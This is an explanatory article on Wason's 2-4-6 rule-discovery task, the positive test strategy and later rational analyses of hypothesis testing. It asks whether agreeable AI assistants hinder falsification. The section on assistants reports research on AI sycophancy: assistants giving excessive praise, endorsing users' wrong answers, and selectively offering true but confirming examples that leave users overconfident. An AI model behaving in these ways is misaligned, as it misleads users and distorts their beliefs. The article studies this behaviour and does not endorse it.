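# Positive test strategy and whether agreeable AI assistants reduce hypothesis falsification

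## The 2-4-6 task and the question about agreeable assistants

In the 2-4-6 task, a participant tries to discover a rule about numbers by proposing examples. The experimenter explains that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a simple rule. The participant then writes down other sets of three numbers, and after each one the experimenter says whether it fits. A common first idea is that the numbers go up by two. The participant tries 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and both fit. After one or two more sets like these, the participant feels sure, announces the rule "numbers increasing by two", and learns that it is wrong. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order.

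The psychologist Peter Wason of University College London introduced the 2-4-6 task in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). It became a standard demonstration of the positive test strategy, the tendency to examine cases that one expects or knows to have the property of interest. People who test a guess only on cases that fit it may never find a case that shows it is wrong. Since 2025, researchers have asked whether AI assistants that agree with their users make such mistakes harder to find.

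### The original experiment

The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that scientific hypotheses differ from other claims in that evidence could refute them. According to *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, an obituary by two of his former students (Evans and Johnson-Laird, 2003), Wason used the 2-4-6 task to study whether people try to refute their own hypotheses. Earlier experiments on how people learn concepts had laid out a fixed set of cards in front of the participant. Someone who guessed "red circles" when the concept was "red figures" could see the red squares and might reconsider. Wason instead had participants invent every triple themselves, so a person with a wrong hypothesis could keep inventing triples that fitted it.

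Wason tested 29 psychology undergraduates, 17 men and 12 women, one at a time. He told them that the rule concerned a relation between the three numbers and not their size, which excluded rules like "all numbers above 50". The students wrote down a reason for choosing each triple. He asked them to use as few triples as possible and reminded them that "your aim is not simply to find numbers which conform to the rule". They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, he told the student, who continued until they found the right rule, they gave up, or the session passed 45 minutes.

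Six of the 29 students gave the true rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one, and one never announced anything. The six had tried an average of 8.0 triples before announcing, compared with 3.68 for the 22. Wason also compared each reason a student had written for a triple with that triple and all the later ones, and counted how many were compatible with the reason and how many were not. The mean ratio of incompatible to compatible triples was 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triples that conflicted with a reason they had given. Since the students were not assigned to these groups, the comparison cannot show whether the six were helped more by trying more triples or by trying different kinds.

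Students tended to keep their first ideas. In 18 of the 22 cases, the reason a student gave for the first triple reappeared as all or part of the first rule the student announced. Of the 31 triples that students tried immediately after learning that a rule was wrong, 16 still fitted that rule. Wason observed that, logically, one would expect people to abandon a rule they knew to be false, but he allowed that some of them may have been testing another feature of it, such as the order of the numbers.

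The rejection did help many of them. Thirteen students announced only one wrong rule, and ten of them gave the true rule at their next attempt; the other three announced nothing more. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study that sets AI models the same task, counts 21 of the 29 students as finding the rule in the end. Wason suggested, as an excuse for the thirteen, that they may have assumed only one rule could fit 2-4-6, because number-series puzzles usually have one correct continuation. He did not think this could excuse the nine who announced two or more wrong rules, because by then they had good evidence that several rules were possible.

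One of those nine, a 19-year-old first-year student, took 17 minutes and made five announcements. She began with 8-10-12, explaining that two is added each time. Next she tried 14-16-18 and 20-22-24, as even numbers in order of magnitude, followed by 1-3-5. All four answers were yes. The last triple was useful because it showed that the numbers didn't have to be even. But all four triples went up by two, and she announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time.

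After being told this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, where the middle number is the average of the other two. She got a yes for both and announced the average rule, which was also wrong. She then tried 3-10-17 and 0-3-6, got two more yeses, and announced that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, which was wrong again. Next she tried 12-8-4, which goes down in fours, and got her only no. Her fourth rule was that the same number is always added to form the next. She then tried 1-4-9, in which the steps are unequal, got a yes, and announced that the rule was any three numbers in order of magnitude.

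Her second, third and fourth rules differed slightly, but every triple she had offered in support of them was a series with equal steps. Three students repeatedly announced the same rule in different words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which a believer can always blame a spell's failure on the magician's mispronouncing it.

### Hypotheses, tests and falsification

The student's first four triples are enough to explain the vocabulary. A hypothesis is the rule a person currently believes may be right, in her case "add two each time". The true rule is the one that in fact decides which triples qualify, here "increasing order". A positive test is a triple that the hypothesis says will qualify, such as 20-22-24. A negative test is a triple that the hypothesis says will not qualify, such as 2-6-10. The words describe the choice of triple and have nothing to do with the answer it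 gets. (The usage in the 1960 paper is different: there a "positive instance" is a triple that gets a yes.)

Falsification is a result that shows the hypothesis to be wrong, and either kind of test can produce it.

| Test of "add two each time" | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test, e.g. 20-22-24 | The hypothesis survives | The hypothesis is false, but this cannot happen when the true rule is "increasing order" |
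| Negative test, e.g. 2-6-10 or 6-4-2 | The hypothesis is false (2-6-10) | The hypothesis survives (6-4-2) |

Every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so the student could have run thousands of positive tests of her first hypothesis without getting a no. To refute it, she needed a triple that broke her rule and still got a yes. A no to 6-4-2 would not have refuted it, because "add two each time" predicts that answer. She found such a triple, 2-6-10, only after she had announced her rule and the experimenter had rejected it.

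The same triple can be a negative test of one hypothesis and a positive test of another. By the time she wrote down 2-6-10, she had moved on to the idea of the average, and the triple was a positive test of that idea. Positive tests can also falsify a hypothesis. Her third rule, equal differences between neighbours, doesn't require the numbers to rise, so 12-8-4 was a positive test of it, and the answer "no" counted against it. Whether a run of positive tests can expose an error depends on how the hypothesis and the true rule overlap.

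Confirmation bias is a looser term that people use for seeking evidence that favours a belief, interpreting mixed evidence as favourable, and remembering the favourable part best. The 2-4-6 task mostly concerns the first of these, because the yes-or-no answers leave little to interpret and the record sheet spares participants from having to remember earlier triples. Even the seeking has more than one possible explanation, since, as Evans and Johnson-Laird note, a person may choose a positive test without any wish to confirm their hypothesis.

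Critics objected early on that the task tricked its participants. The objection has some merit, because Wason designed the experiment so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly lead to a wrong conclusion. The rule was very broad and the starting example suggested narrower ones, so the result of six right out of 29 can't be used to estimate how often the same habit misleads people elsewhere. Wason replied in a 1968 paper that he had mainly wanted to see how people behaved once their hypotheses had received support, not whether they found the rule. Evans and Johnson-Laird describe a later study in which people who had announced a wrong hypothesis were asked, "if you were wrong, how could you find out?" Most replied that they would go on producing triples that fitted their hypothesis. This is harder to explain as the result of a trick, since the question itself invited them to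 imagine being wrong.

### What an agreeable assistant may do

The students had an experimenter to tell them when a rule was wrong. Outside the laboratory, Wason wrote, "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", and people can only check them against the evidence. Many people now put their half-formed ideas to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Developers train them further to hold conversations and carry out requests, using people's reactions to their answers. Users often rate answers highly when they find them agreeable, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) names this as a source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to side with the user's stated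 view at the expense of accuracy.

Measured rates of sycophancy depend a good deal on what counts as sycophancy. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran an automatic classifier over roughly 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people had asked for personal guidance. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a rate of 9% overall, 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Later models had lower rates. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give in when users dispute a fact, but as the least sycophantic on one that looks at validation and framing when people ask for advice. They also surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, though they differed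 widely over which behaviours count as sycophancy.

An assistant can be agreeable in different ways, and the difference matters a great deal to someone testing a hypothesis. Suppose the student had told an assistant, after her fourth triple, that she thought the rule was to add two each time, and the assistant had the true rule in its instructions. It could praise her, endorse her answer, or give her more triples that fit her guess.

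Praise would be a remark about the student or her work, for instance that she has a sharp eye for patterns. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) call praise sycophantic when it exceeds what the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability warrant. By that measure, they found excessive praise in 15.1% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely by subject. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning, while human annotators judged its praise excessive in 1.0% of its chemistry answers and none of its economics answers. A number puzzle has a definite answer and seems more like the chemistry questions than the moral dilemmas, so it might draw less flattery. Praise also supplies no triple and need not include a verdict on the rule, so any harm would come from changing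 how the student feels about going on.

An assistant endorses a user's hypothesis when it tells her, for example, that the rule is indeed to add two. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A model is agreeing sycophantically if it answers 6 to a neutral question but repeats this user's 5. The neutral question rules out the possibility that the model simply gets the sum wrong. The researchers then examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activations without it from the average activations with it, which gave them a direction in which to push the model. Pushing towards sycophantic agreement made it more frequent but left praise largely unchanged, and pushing towards praise had little effect on agreement.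 A developer who trains a model to flatter less may therefore find that it still endorses wrong answers.

AI models often agree with users outside arithmetic too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. For the student, a false endorsement would replace the experimenter's "wrong". In 1960, ten of the thirteen students who gave a single wrong rule found the true one just after hearing that word.

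The assistant might also pass no judgement and offer 30-32-34 and 7-9-11 as further triples that qualify, which they do. These are hypothesis-consistent examples, meaning that the assistant supplies them because they fit the user's guess, and she cannot learn from them that "add two each time" is too narrow. This is harder to spot than flattery because everything the assistant says is true. Ye and colleagues class the selective use of evidence as an implicit form of sycophancy. The researchers they surveyed rated implicit support for a user's position about as sycophantic as open agreement, at 1.20 and 1.13 on a scale from −3 to +3. Researchers have studied the implicit form less. Of the 70 papers in the review by Ye and colleagues, 44 dealt with models that openly give in to a user's factual error and 16 with selective framing or evidence on matters of opinion. They also found that neither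 OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published principles, as of May 2026, clearly addressed implicit sycophancy.

Examples that fit a user's guess can mislead even a user who has no confirmation bias. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that the user only has to treat the examples as a fair sample of everything that fits the rule, when the assistant picked them to match the guess. Chandra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Their chatbot could state only true facts but could choose which ones to mention, and it still made some ideally rational simulated users nearly certain of something false. Both arguments concern idealised reasoners, and real users could do better or worse.

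Some evidence from real users suggests that the distinction matters. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people more certain and their attitudes more extreme by presenting facts one-sidedly, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. In an experiment that varied only an assistant's warmth, users could thus be contented but change their beliefs little, and researchers might wrongly conclude that agreeable assistants are harmless. Batista and Griffiths, who built a chatbot version of the 2-4-6 task, accordingly tested the enthusiastic assistant and the one that picks confirming triples in separate conditions.

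### Two questions about assistants and falsification

There are two different ways an agreeable assistant could keep someone from discovering an error, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

One question is whether the evidence an assistant gives the user rules out a wrong hypothesis. If the assistant gives the student 30-32-34, the example is consistent with "add two each time". If it gives her 2-6-10 and tells her that it fits the rule, the example refutes her hypothesis without her having to test anything. A researcher can study this by varying the examples and comparing discovery rates, the share of participants in each group who end by stating the true rule. This question has little to do with how well the participants would have tested the rule by themselves.

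Another question is whether the assistant changes which tests users choose for themselves. Praise or a false endorsement contains no new triple, but it might lead the student to stop after 1-3-5 when she would otherwise have tried 1-4-9. It might also make no difference, or make a suspicious user test more thoroughly. Answering the question requires recording, as in the 1960 experiment, how many triples people propose before they commit to an answer and how many of those triples do not fit their own hypothesis.

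The discovery rate alone cannot show whether an agreeable assistant reduces falsification. When few people find the rule, they may have stopped looking, or they may have kept looking just as widely while the assistant's one-sided examples outweighed what they found. Participants who receive fitting triples but can also propose their own may still try 1-50-99 and correct their hypothesis. An experiment in which participants only receive triples can show how the supplied evidence affects a hypothesis, but not how those participants would have tested it themselves.

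## How a positive test differs from seeking confirmation

In Wason's experiment, 1-3-5 was a positive test of the hypothesis "add two each time" and got a yes. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same triple would have got a no and refuted the hypothesis. The person would have chosen the triple for the same reason in both cases, because they did not know the true rule.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that psychologists had been using "seeking disconfirmation" for two different activities. One is negative testing, which means trying cases that you predict will not qualify. The other is trying the cases most likely to prove you wrong. Popper had recommended looking for refutations, but the experiments mostly counted negative tests, as if the two were the same. McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing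 and Evaluation*, says this confuses disconfirmation as a goal with disconfirmation as a strategy. Klayman and Ha proposed the term "positive test strategy" for much of what other researchers had called confirmation bias.

Studies of interviewing show that a positive test can be informative or uninformative. Psychologists asked people to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert by choosing questions from a list. Many chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that question, so the answer could hardly count against the hypothesis. In later studies, people testing whether someone was an introvert tended to ask things like "Are you shy?" This is also a positive test, since an introvert should say yes, but an extrovert will probably say no. Klayman and Ha thought the problem with the party question was that the answer revealed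 little about the stranger, and that people had wrongly expected it to reveal more.

### Five relations between the hypothesis and the true rule

Suppose the hypothesis is always "add two each time" but the true rule varies. The set of triples that fit the hypothesis can then relate to the set that fits the true rule in five ways.

| The hypothesis is... | Example of a true rule | Positive test that falsifies | Negative test that falsifies |
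|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower than the true rule | Increasing order | None exists | 2-4-7 gets a yes |
| Overlapping with it | Three even numbers | 1-3-5 gets a no | 4-6-2 gets a yes |
| Broader than it | Consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5 gets a no | None exists |
| Disjoint from it | Decreasing order | 8-10-12 gets a no, as every positive test would | 6-4-2 gets a yes |
| Identical to it | Add two each time | None exists | None exists |

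Wason's participants were usually in the situation in the top row, where every triple that fit their hypothesis qualified, but so did some that didn't fit. A positive test checks whether fitting the hypothesis is enough for a triple to qualify, while a negative test checks whether it is necessary.

A person whose hypothesis is too broad has the opposite problem. Suppose the true rule is "consecutive even numbers" and the person's hypothesis also allows consecutive odd numbers. They can try 2-4-7, 9-1-5 and 6-4-2, get a no each time as predicted, and never learn that odd numbers don't qualify. Advising them to keep trying cases that break their own rule would do harm, because only a positive test can reveal the mistake.

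Klayman and Ha give the everyday example of a manufacturer that believes television commercials are the way to sell its products. If any visual medium works, its television commercials will keep succeeding, and it will learn that magazines work too only by trying something it expects to fail. If only prime-time television works, its experiments with radio and newspapers will keep failing as expected, and it will discover its error by running a commercial in the afternoon. If the ads work because they are funny, either a serious commercial that fails or a funny poster that succeeds would refute the belief.

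The disjoint relation cannot occur in the 2-4-6 task when the hypothesis fits the starting triple, because that triple also satisfies the true rule. When the hypothesis is identical to the true rule, every answer matches the prediction, but this proves the hypothesis only if the number of possible cases is finite and the person checks them all. A participant whose hypothesis is too narrow also gets only the expected answers if they run only positive tests, so neither participant can tell from the answers whether their hypothesis is correct or too narrow.

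### Which test is more likely to falsify

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases satisfy the true rule. The hypothesis also picks out 100 cases, but only 60 of them satisfy the rule. It therefore wrongly includes 40 cases and misses another 40, for a total of 80 errors.

Someone who runs a positive test picks one of the 100 cases that fit the hypothesis. Forty of these would falsify it, so the chance of falsification is 0.40. Someone who runs a negative test picks one of the 900 cases that do not fit. Forty of these would falsify the hypothesis too, so the chance is 40 in 900, or about 0.044. The chance is lower because the same number of errors is spread over nine times as many cases.

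Klayman and Ha derived the general relation. Let p(t) be the proportion of all cases that satisfy the true rule and p(h) the proportion that fit the hypothesis. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test falsifies the hypothesis, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. A positive test falsifies unless the case also satisfies the true rule:

z⁺ = 1 − p(t and h) / p(h)

The cases that satisfy both are all those that satisfy the true rule, minus the ones that the hypothesis leaves out:

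p(t and h) = p(t) − p(t and not h)

The cases left out make up a share z⁻ of everything outside the hypothesis:

p(t and not h) = z⁻ × (1 − p(h))

Putting these together gives

z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

In the example, p(t) and p(h) are both 0.10, so the first two terms cancel and z⁺ is 0.044 × 0.90/0.10, which is 0.40. The same cancellation happens whenever the hypothesis covers as many cases as the true rule, and it leaves a simple ratio:

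z⁺/z⁻ = (1 − p(t)) / p(t)

A positive test is nine times as likely as a negative test to falsify the hypothesis when one case in ten qualifies, and 99 times as likely when one in a hundred does. The two are equally likely to falsify it when half of all cases qualify, and negative tests are the better choice when more than half do.

Under the formula, a positive test is more likely than a negative test to falsify a wrong hypothesis whenever the hypothesis covers fewer than half of all cases and at least as many as the true rule. If the hypothesis covers fewer cases than the true rule, the better test depends on how much the two sets of cases overlap.

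People often try to explain uncommon things. Klayman and Ha give the example of schizophrenia, which affects fewer than one person in a hundred. McKenzie notes that people look for the cause of a plane crash, not of a normal flight, and describes a 2001 experiment in which participants tended to phrase "if... then..." hypotheses in terms of rare events. This supports the assumption that p(t) is small. The other assumption, that the hypothesis is about the right size, has less support. Klayman and Ha argue that people will have little confidence in a hypothesis they believe predicts far too many or far too few cases, but people can be wrong about how many it should predict.

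The 2-4-6 task is an example. Three different numbers can be arranged in six ways, only one of which is increasing, so p(t) for the rule "increasing order" is about one in six, well below a half. But the hypothesis "add two each time" is far too small. Of the million possible triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 are in increasing order and just 96 go up by two each time, so the rule covers about 1,700 times as many triples as the hypothesis. All 96 fit the rule, which makes z⁺ zero, and the formula then gives a z⁻ of about 0.16. A participant who picked triples at random from outside the hypothesis would therefore get a refuting yes about once in six tries.

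These calculations treat a single unexpected answer as decisive. But answers can be wrong, and even the best available rule may have exceptions, so Klayman and Ha also calculated how much a test should change a person's belief on average. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being right and expects a positive test to come out negative 40% of the time. If answers are reliable, a no lowers the belief from 50% to zero, and a yes raises it to 83% (0.5 divided by 0.6). Multiplying each change by its probability gives 20 percentage points for each answer, or 40 in total.

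The expected change is therefore twice the chance of falsification times the initial belief, so the test more likely to falsify should also change the belief more. When answers are unreliable, one first subtracts the rate of unexpected answers that even the best rule would produce. Positive tests keep their advantage under the same conditions as long as this rate is similar for both kinds of test. The calculation also shows that a yes can be evidence, and that this evidence is strongest when the person thought a no was likely. If a no was impossible, a yes should not change the belief.

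### Tests on known positives

In the 2-4-6 task, a participant picks a triple, then learns whether it fits the rule. A doctor studying schizophrenia can work in the other direction, starting with people who have the diagnosis and checking whether they have the family history and home life that the hypothesis specifies. Each patient is a known positive, a case already known to satisfy the true rule. If a patient lacks that background, the hypothesis fails to cover a case that it should.

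A negative test reveals the same kind of error as checking a known qualifying triple against the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is "add two each time." One person tries 2-4-7, which doesn't fit, and discovers that it qualifies. Another learns that 2-4-7 qualifies, then compares it with the hypothesis and sees that it doesn't fit. Both find the same counterexample, but their chances of finding one can be very different, because the first person draws from triples that don't fit the hypothesis and the second from triples that qualify.

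Klayman and Ha compared four tests, including tests on known negatives, such as people without schizophrenia. The chances below are for the 1,000-case example.

| Test | Cases it draws from | Error it can reveal | Chance of falsifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 100 that fit the hypothesis | Fits but does not qualify | 0.40 |
| Test on a known negative | 900 that do not qualify | Fits but does not qualify | 0.044 |
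| Test on a known positive | 100 that qualify | Qualifies but does not fit | 0.40 |
| Negative test | 900 that do not fit the hypothesis | Qualifies but does not fit | 0.044 |

A test on a known positive is (1 − p(h))/p(t) times as likely to falsify the hypothesis as a negative test, which is nine times here. Together, positive tests and known positives can reveal both kinds of error. Meteorologists studying which conditions produce tornadoes do well to visit places where they expect a tornado and places where someone has just seen one. They would learn much less by searching for tornadoes in calm weather. This is why Klayman and Ha's definition of the positive test strategy includes examining cases known to have the property as well as cases expected to have it.

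The 2-4-6 task allows only half of this strategy. Participants start with one known positive, the triple 2-4-6, and form their hypothesis to fit it, but they cannot ask for another known positive. If they could, and the experimenter picked at random from the 161,700 increasing triples between 1 and 100, the example (13-58-71, say) would refute "add two each time" more than 99.9% of the time. A random negative test would refute it about 16% of the time.

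The 99.9% figure depends on the experimenter ignoring the participant's hypothesis when choosing the example. An example that fits the hypothesis, such as 30-32-34, is also a known positive, but it cannot falsify that hypothesis.

### Later arguments that positive testing is rational

Klayman and Ha asked how best to test one hypothesis, but a participant in the 2-4-6 task wants to find the true rule among a great many possible rules, most of which they haven't thought of yet. *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse* (Perfors and Navarro, 2009) treats this search as a version of twenty questions.

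In that game, the most informative question is one whose answer would be yes under half of the remaining rules, because either answer then eliminates half of them. With 128 equally likely rules, seven such questions are enough to find the right one. Perfors and Navarro assume, however, that people can think of only a few rules at a time, and that the rules are sparse, meaning that on average a rule is true of fewer than half of all cases. If each rule is true of 20% of cases, a case picked at random will fit only about 26 of the 128 rules, so the answer will usually be no, which eliminates only those 26.

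Positive testing helps correct the imbalance. If the learner has seven rules in mind, a case that fits all seven will fit about 31 of the 128 possible rules on average, while a case that fits none of the seven will fit about 24. Since 31 is closer to the ideal of 64, the positive test is somewhat more informative, and its advantage grows as the learner rules out more of the other rules. Perfors and Navarro simulated a game with these figures and 50 possible cases. Positive testing eliminated wrong rules faster than negative testing and was much more likely to identify the true rule within a given number of questions.

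They also asked 16 people to list rules that could pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000, and got 70 different rules. For most of the rules that at least two people listed, they calculated the share of numbers covered, and 83% of these rules covered a fifth of the numbers or less. The sample is small and the rules are about single numbers rather than triples, but the result fits the assumption of sparsity.

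Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, tried to explain why people's hypotheses would be sparse. They assumed that things in a good category are more similar to each other than to things outside it. Small groups can be very good or very bad by this standard because their average similarity depends on only a few pairs, while in large groups the similar and dissimilar pairs tend to cancel out. Among the digits from 0 to 9, for example, 2, 4 and 6 form a fairly good group, but the other seven are a mixture. When the researchers scored all 32,768 possible groupings of 15 kinship terms, using existing data on how similar people find them, the best were mostly small. A person who considers only good categories will therefore tend to consider small ones.

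The argument also assumes that the rules are independent, so you can't predict which cases fit one rule from which cases fit another. Navarro and Perfors acknowledge that people can do better than positive testing when they know how the possibilities are related, as when they open a game of twenty questions by asking whether the object is an animal. Positive testing also loses its advantage once the learner can keep all the remaining rules in mind, because the learner can then look for a case that fits half of them.

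The 2009 paper presents Wason's task as the kind of problem for which positive testing is optimal, because there are too many rules to keep in mind and no easy way to exploit relations among them. The 2011 paper is more cautious and cites the task as an example of an optimal strategy failing. By assuming that rules are independent, the model seems to leave out what makes the task hard. In a domain of 50 cases where each rule covers a random 20%, the chance that one given rule lies entirely inside another is 0.84 to the power of 50, or about one in 6,000, so some positive test in the simulation could nearly always refute a wrong hypothesis.

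Rules about number triples overlap in a much more orderly way. Every triple that fits "add two each time" also fits "increasing order", "equal steps" and "all odd or all even". A yes to 20-22-24 eliminates many rules, such as "numbers below ten" and "numbers that add up to 12", so the participant makes some progress. But no positive test of "add two each time" can eliminate that hypothesis or distinguish it from the broader rules that contain it.

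Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, defend positive testing under a different condition, where each hypothesis predicts a single next event in a sequence. They prove that testing the predicted event is optimal both for gaining information and for falsifying the current hypothesis. The proof assumes that people make predictions in line with Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, and that they test the hypothesis they consider most probable. Four experiments on people's predictions and choices supported these assumptions.

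A small example shows why determinism matters for falsification. Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 6, and you think there is a 60% chance that the next number is 8, a 30% chance that it is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 12. Your hypothesis predicts 8. If you ask whether the next number is 8, there is a 40% chance that the answer is no, which would refute your hypothesis. If you ask whether it is 10, there is a 30% chance that the answer is yes, which would also refute it. Asking about 8 is never the worse choice, because its chance of refuting your hypothesis is the combined chance of all the other numbers.

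This reasoning assumes there is only one right answer, but in the 2-4-6 task many triples qualify. After 2 and 4, the rule "increasing order" allows 5, 6, 7 or 100 as the third number, so a yes to 2-4-6 does not show whether 2-4-7 would also get a yes. The true rule is therefore not deterministic in the sense the proof requires, so the result does not apply to it.

### When people do not know which relation holds

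People cannot choose a test based on how their hypothesis relates to the true rule unless they already know the true rule. Klayman and Ha acknowledge that people usually have "no way of knowing which" situation they are in, but argue that they can still make a reasonable choice from what they do know. For example, it is easier to estimate how many people have schizophrenia than to discover what causes it. From a rough estimate of how common something is and a sense of how many cases the hypothesis covers, people can judge which test is more likely to falsify the hypothesis.

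Which error is worse can also guide the choice of test. A personnel director who worries more about hiring someone incompetent than about turning away someone good should check how the people hired perform, which is positive testing. With a serious infectious disease, missing a real case is worse than treating a healthy person, so doctors should look for missed cases among people who tested negative.

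Sometimes only one kind of test is practical. A university can see how the students it admitted are doing, but to learn whether it rejects good applicants, it would have to admit some of the people it would otherwise reject. Checking only the admitted students is still useful if few applicants could succeed and the university admits about the right number, because a given acceptance is then more likely to be a mistake than a given rejection.

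This reply doesn't help Wason's participants much. Nobody told them how many triples fit the rule, and anyone who assumed that "add two each time" covered about as many was repeating the hypothesis's own mistake. They could have estimated the number by trying triples at random. About one in six would have got a yes, and nearly every yes would have refuted the hypothesis. So in this task, checking the assumption that justifies positive testing would have required negative tests.

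People do seem to adjust how they test when they have information about a category's size. Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014), in *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*, had 180 people sort 64 drawings of plankton into a target kind and the rest. Participants knew whether the target kind made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the drawings, and they could ask for labelled examples of either kind, that is, known positives or known negatives. Most often they asked for equal numbers of both. Among those who favoured one kind, more favoured whichever was rarer, even when that meant asking mainly for examples outside the target kind. Overall, 52% of requests were for the target kind, which suggests only a slight preference for positive examples. The adjustment was statistically clear only in the rounds where people sorted nearly everything correctly.

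Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors (2016), in *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search*, found a similar pattern in a game based on Battleship, where players tried to discover how ships were arranged. Players asked for less positive evidence as the hypotheses covered more of the possible cases, and when the hypotheses were large, they asked for negative evidence more often than positive. These experiments count against the idea that people always run positive tests. They do not show that people would notice that they had initially misjudged how common the qualifying cases are, as Wason's participants needed to do.

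Someone who cannot tell how their hypothesis relates to the true rule can still be careful about what they conclude from a run of expected answers. McKenzie uses "confirmation bias" to mean testing or evaluating a hypothesis in ways that systematically produce too much confidence in it, and argues that positive testing need not have this effect. On this view, Wason's participants could reasonably have tried 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, but they erred by becoming confident without allowing for other triples that fit the rule and that such tests could never reveal.

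Questioners can also become overconfident because people tend to say yes when asked a question in conversation. According to McKenzie, interviewers apparently fail to allow for this. An interviewer who mostly asks questions that should get a yes if the hypothesis is right will find more support for it than the facts justify. Wason's participants did not have this problem because the experimenter always answered accurately, but a user who asks a sycophantic assistant the same kind of question may well have it.

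## What leads people to test outside their own hypothesis

In the standard 2-4-6 task, only about one in five people names the true rule on the first attempt. For decades, psychologists have tried to raise that figure by changing the instructions, the answers people receive, the starting examples, or whether people work alone or with others. Some of these changes get people to run more negative tests but don't help them find the rule. One of the most successful changes helps even though people keep testing cases that fit their hypothesis.

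### Telling people to disconfirm

In 1978 Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney tested whether teaching people to look for evidence against their hypotheses would make them do it. Participants fired particles through an "artificial universe" of 27 shapes on nine computer screens to work out its laws of motion. Invisible boundaries around two-thirds of the shapes deflected the particles. Half the participants had extensive instruction in the logic of falsification, but confirmation remained the usual strategy. *When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, reports that the few who readily dropped a hypothesis after contrary evidence were further from the laws at the end than at the start.

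In 1980, Tweney and colleagues tested the instruction to disconfirm hypotheses on the 2-4-6 task. They gave people this instruction in one experiment, and in another they introduced the idea only after people had formed a firm hypothesis. In both, participants proposed more triples that didn't fit their own hypotheses but found the rule no more often.

Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, got a different result. Their disconfirming group did better than the others, and it sought and obtained more refutations. Gorman and Gorman say a critical difference from earlier attempts was that participants did not learn whether a guess was right until the experiment was over.

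An experimenter who rejects a wrong rule tells people what a refuting test would have shown them, as happened with many of Wason's students. People who can count on such a rejection may have less to gain from trying to refute their own guesses than someone working alone or with an assistant that endorses every guess.

Freedom to choose tests may also matter. Gorman (1981), in *How Communication and Confirmatory Strategies Affect the Search for Truth*, found that groups did better with instructions to disconfirm when they had the most freedom to design their own experiments. When their choice was limited, groups told to confirm could come across refutations by luck.

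The breadth of the true rule matters too. *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses* (Gorman, Stafford and Gorman, 1987) replaced the rule "increasing order" with "three different numbers", which about 97% of the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100 satisfy. The disconfirming group tried more triples that did not fit their hypotheses but did not do significantly better. A participant can refute "add two each time" with 2-4-7 and "increasing order" with 6-4-2. These results show that each guess is too narrow, but the participant will keep hearing yes, and won't learn what the rule excludes, until they happen to repeat a number.

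Poletiek argued in 1996 that people cannot sensibly follow the instruction to falsify their own hypothesis. A participant's hypothesis is their best guess. If they expected a triple to refute it, they would have to expect the guess to be wrong, and then it would no longer be their best guess.

Poletiek's data, as reported in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth* (Cowley and Byrne, 2005), fit the argument. Among participants told to get their hypothesis rejected, 54% of tests were negative tests that they expected to get a no, and 32% were positive tests that they expected to get a yes. In both cases, they expected the hypothesis to survive. In a group told simply to test, 86% of tests were positive tests with an expected yes, and nobody ran a negative test expecting a yes. The instruction to seek rejection changed the triples people chose much more than it changed what they expected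 to happen.

The instruction can still be useful, because a person can pick the test most likely to refute a hypothesis while expecting the hypothesis to survive. The triple 2-4-7 refutes "add two each time" whatever the participant expected. But that expectation may explain why people who try to follow the instruction often settle for 6-4-2, which doesn't fit the hypothesis and gets the "no" that the hypothesis predicts.

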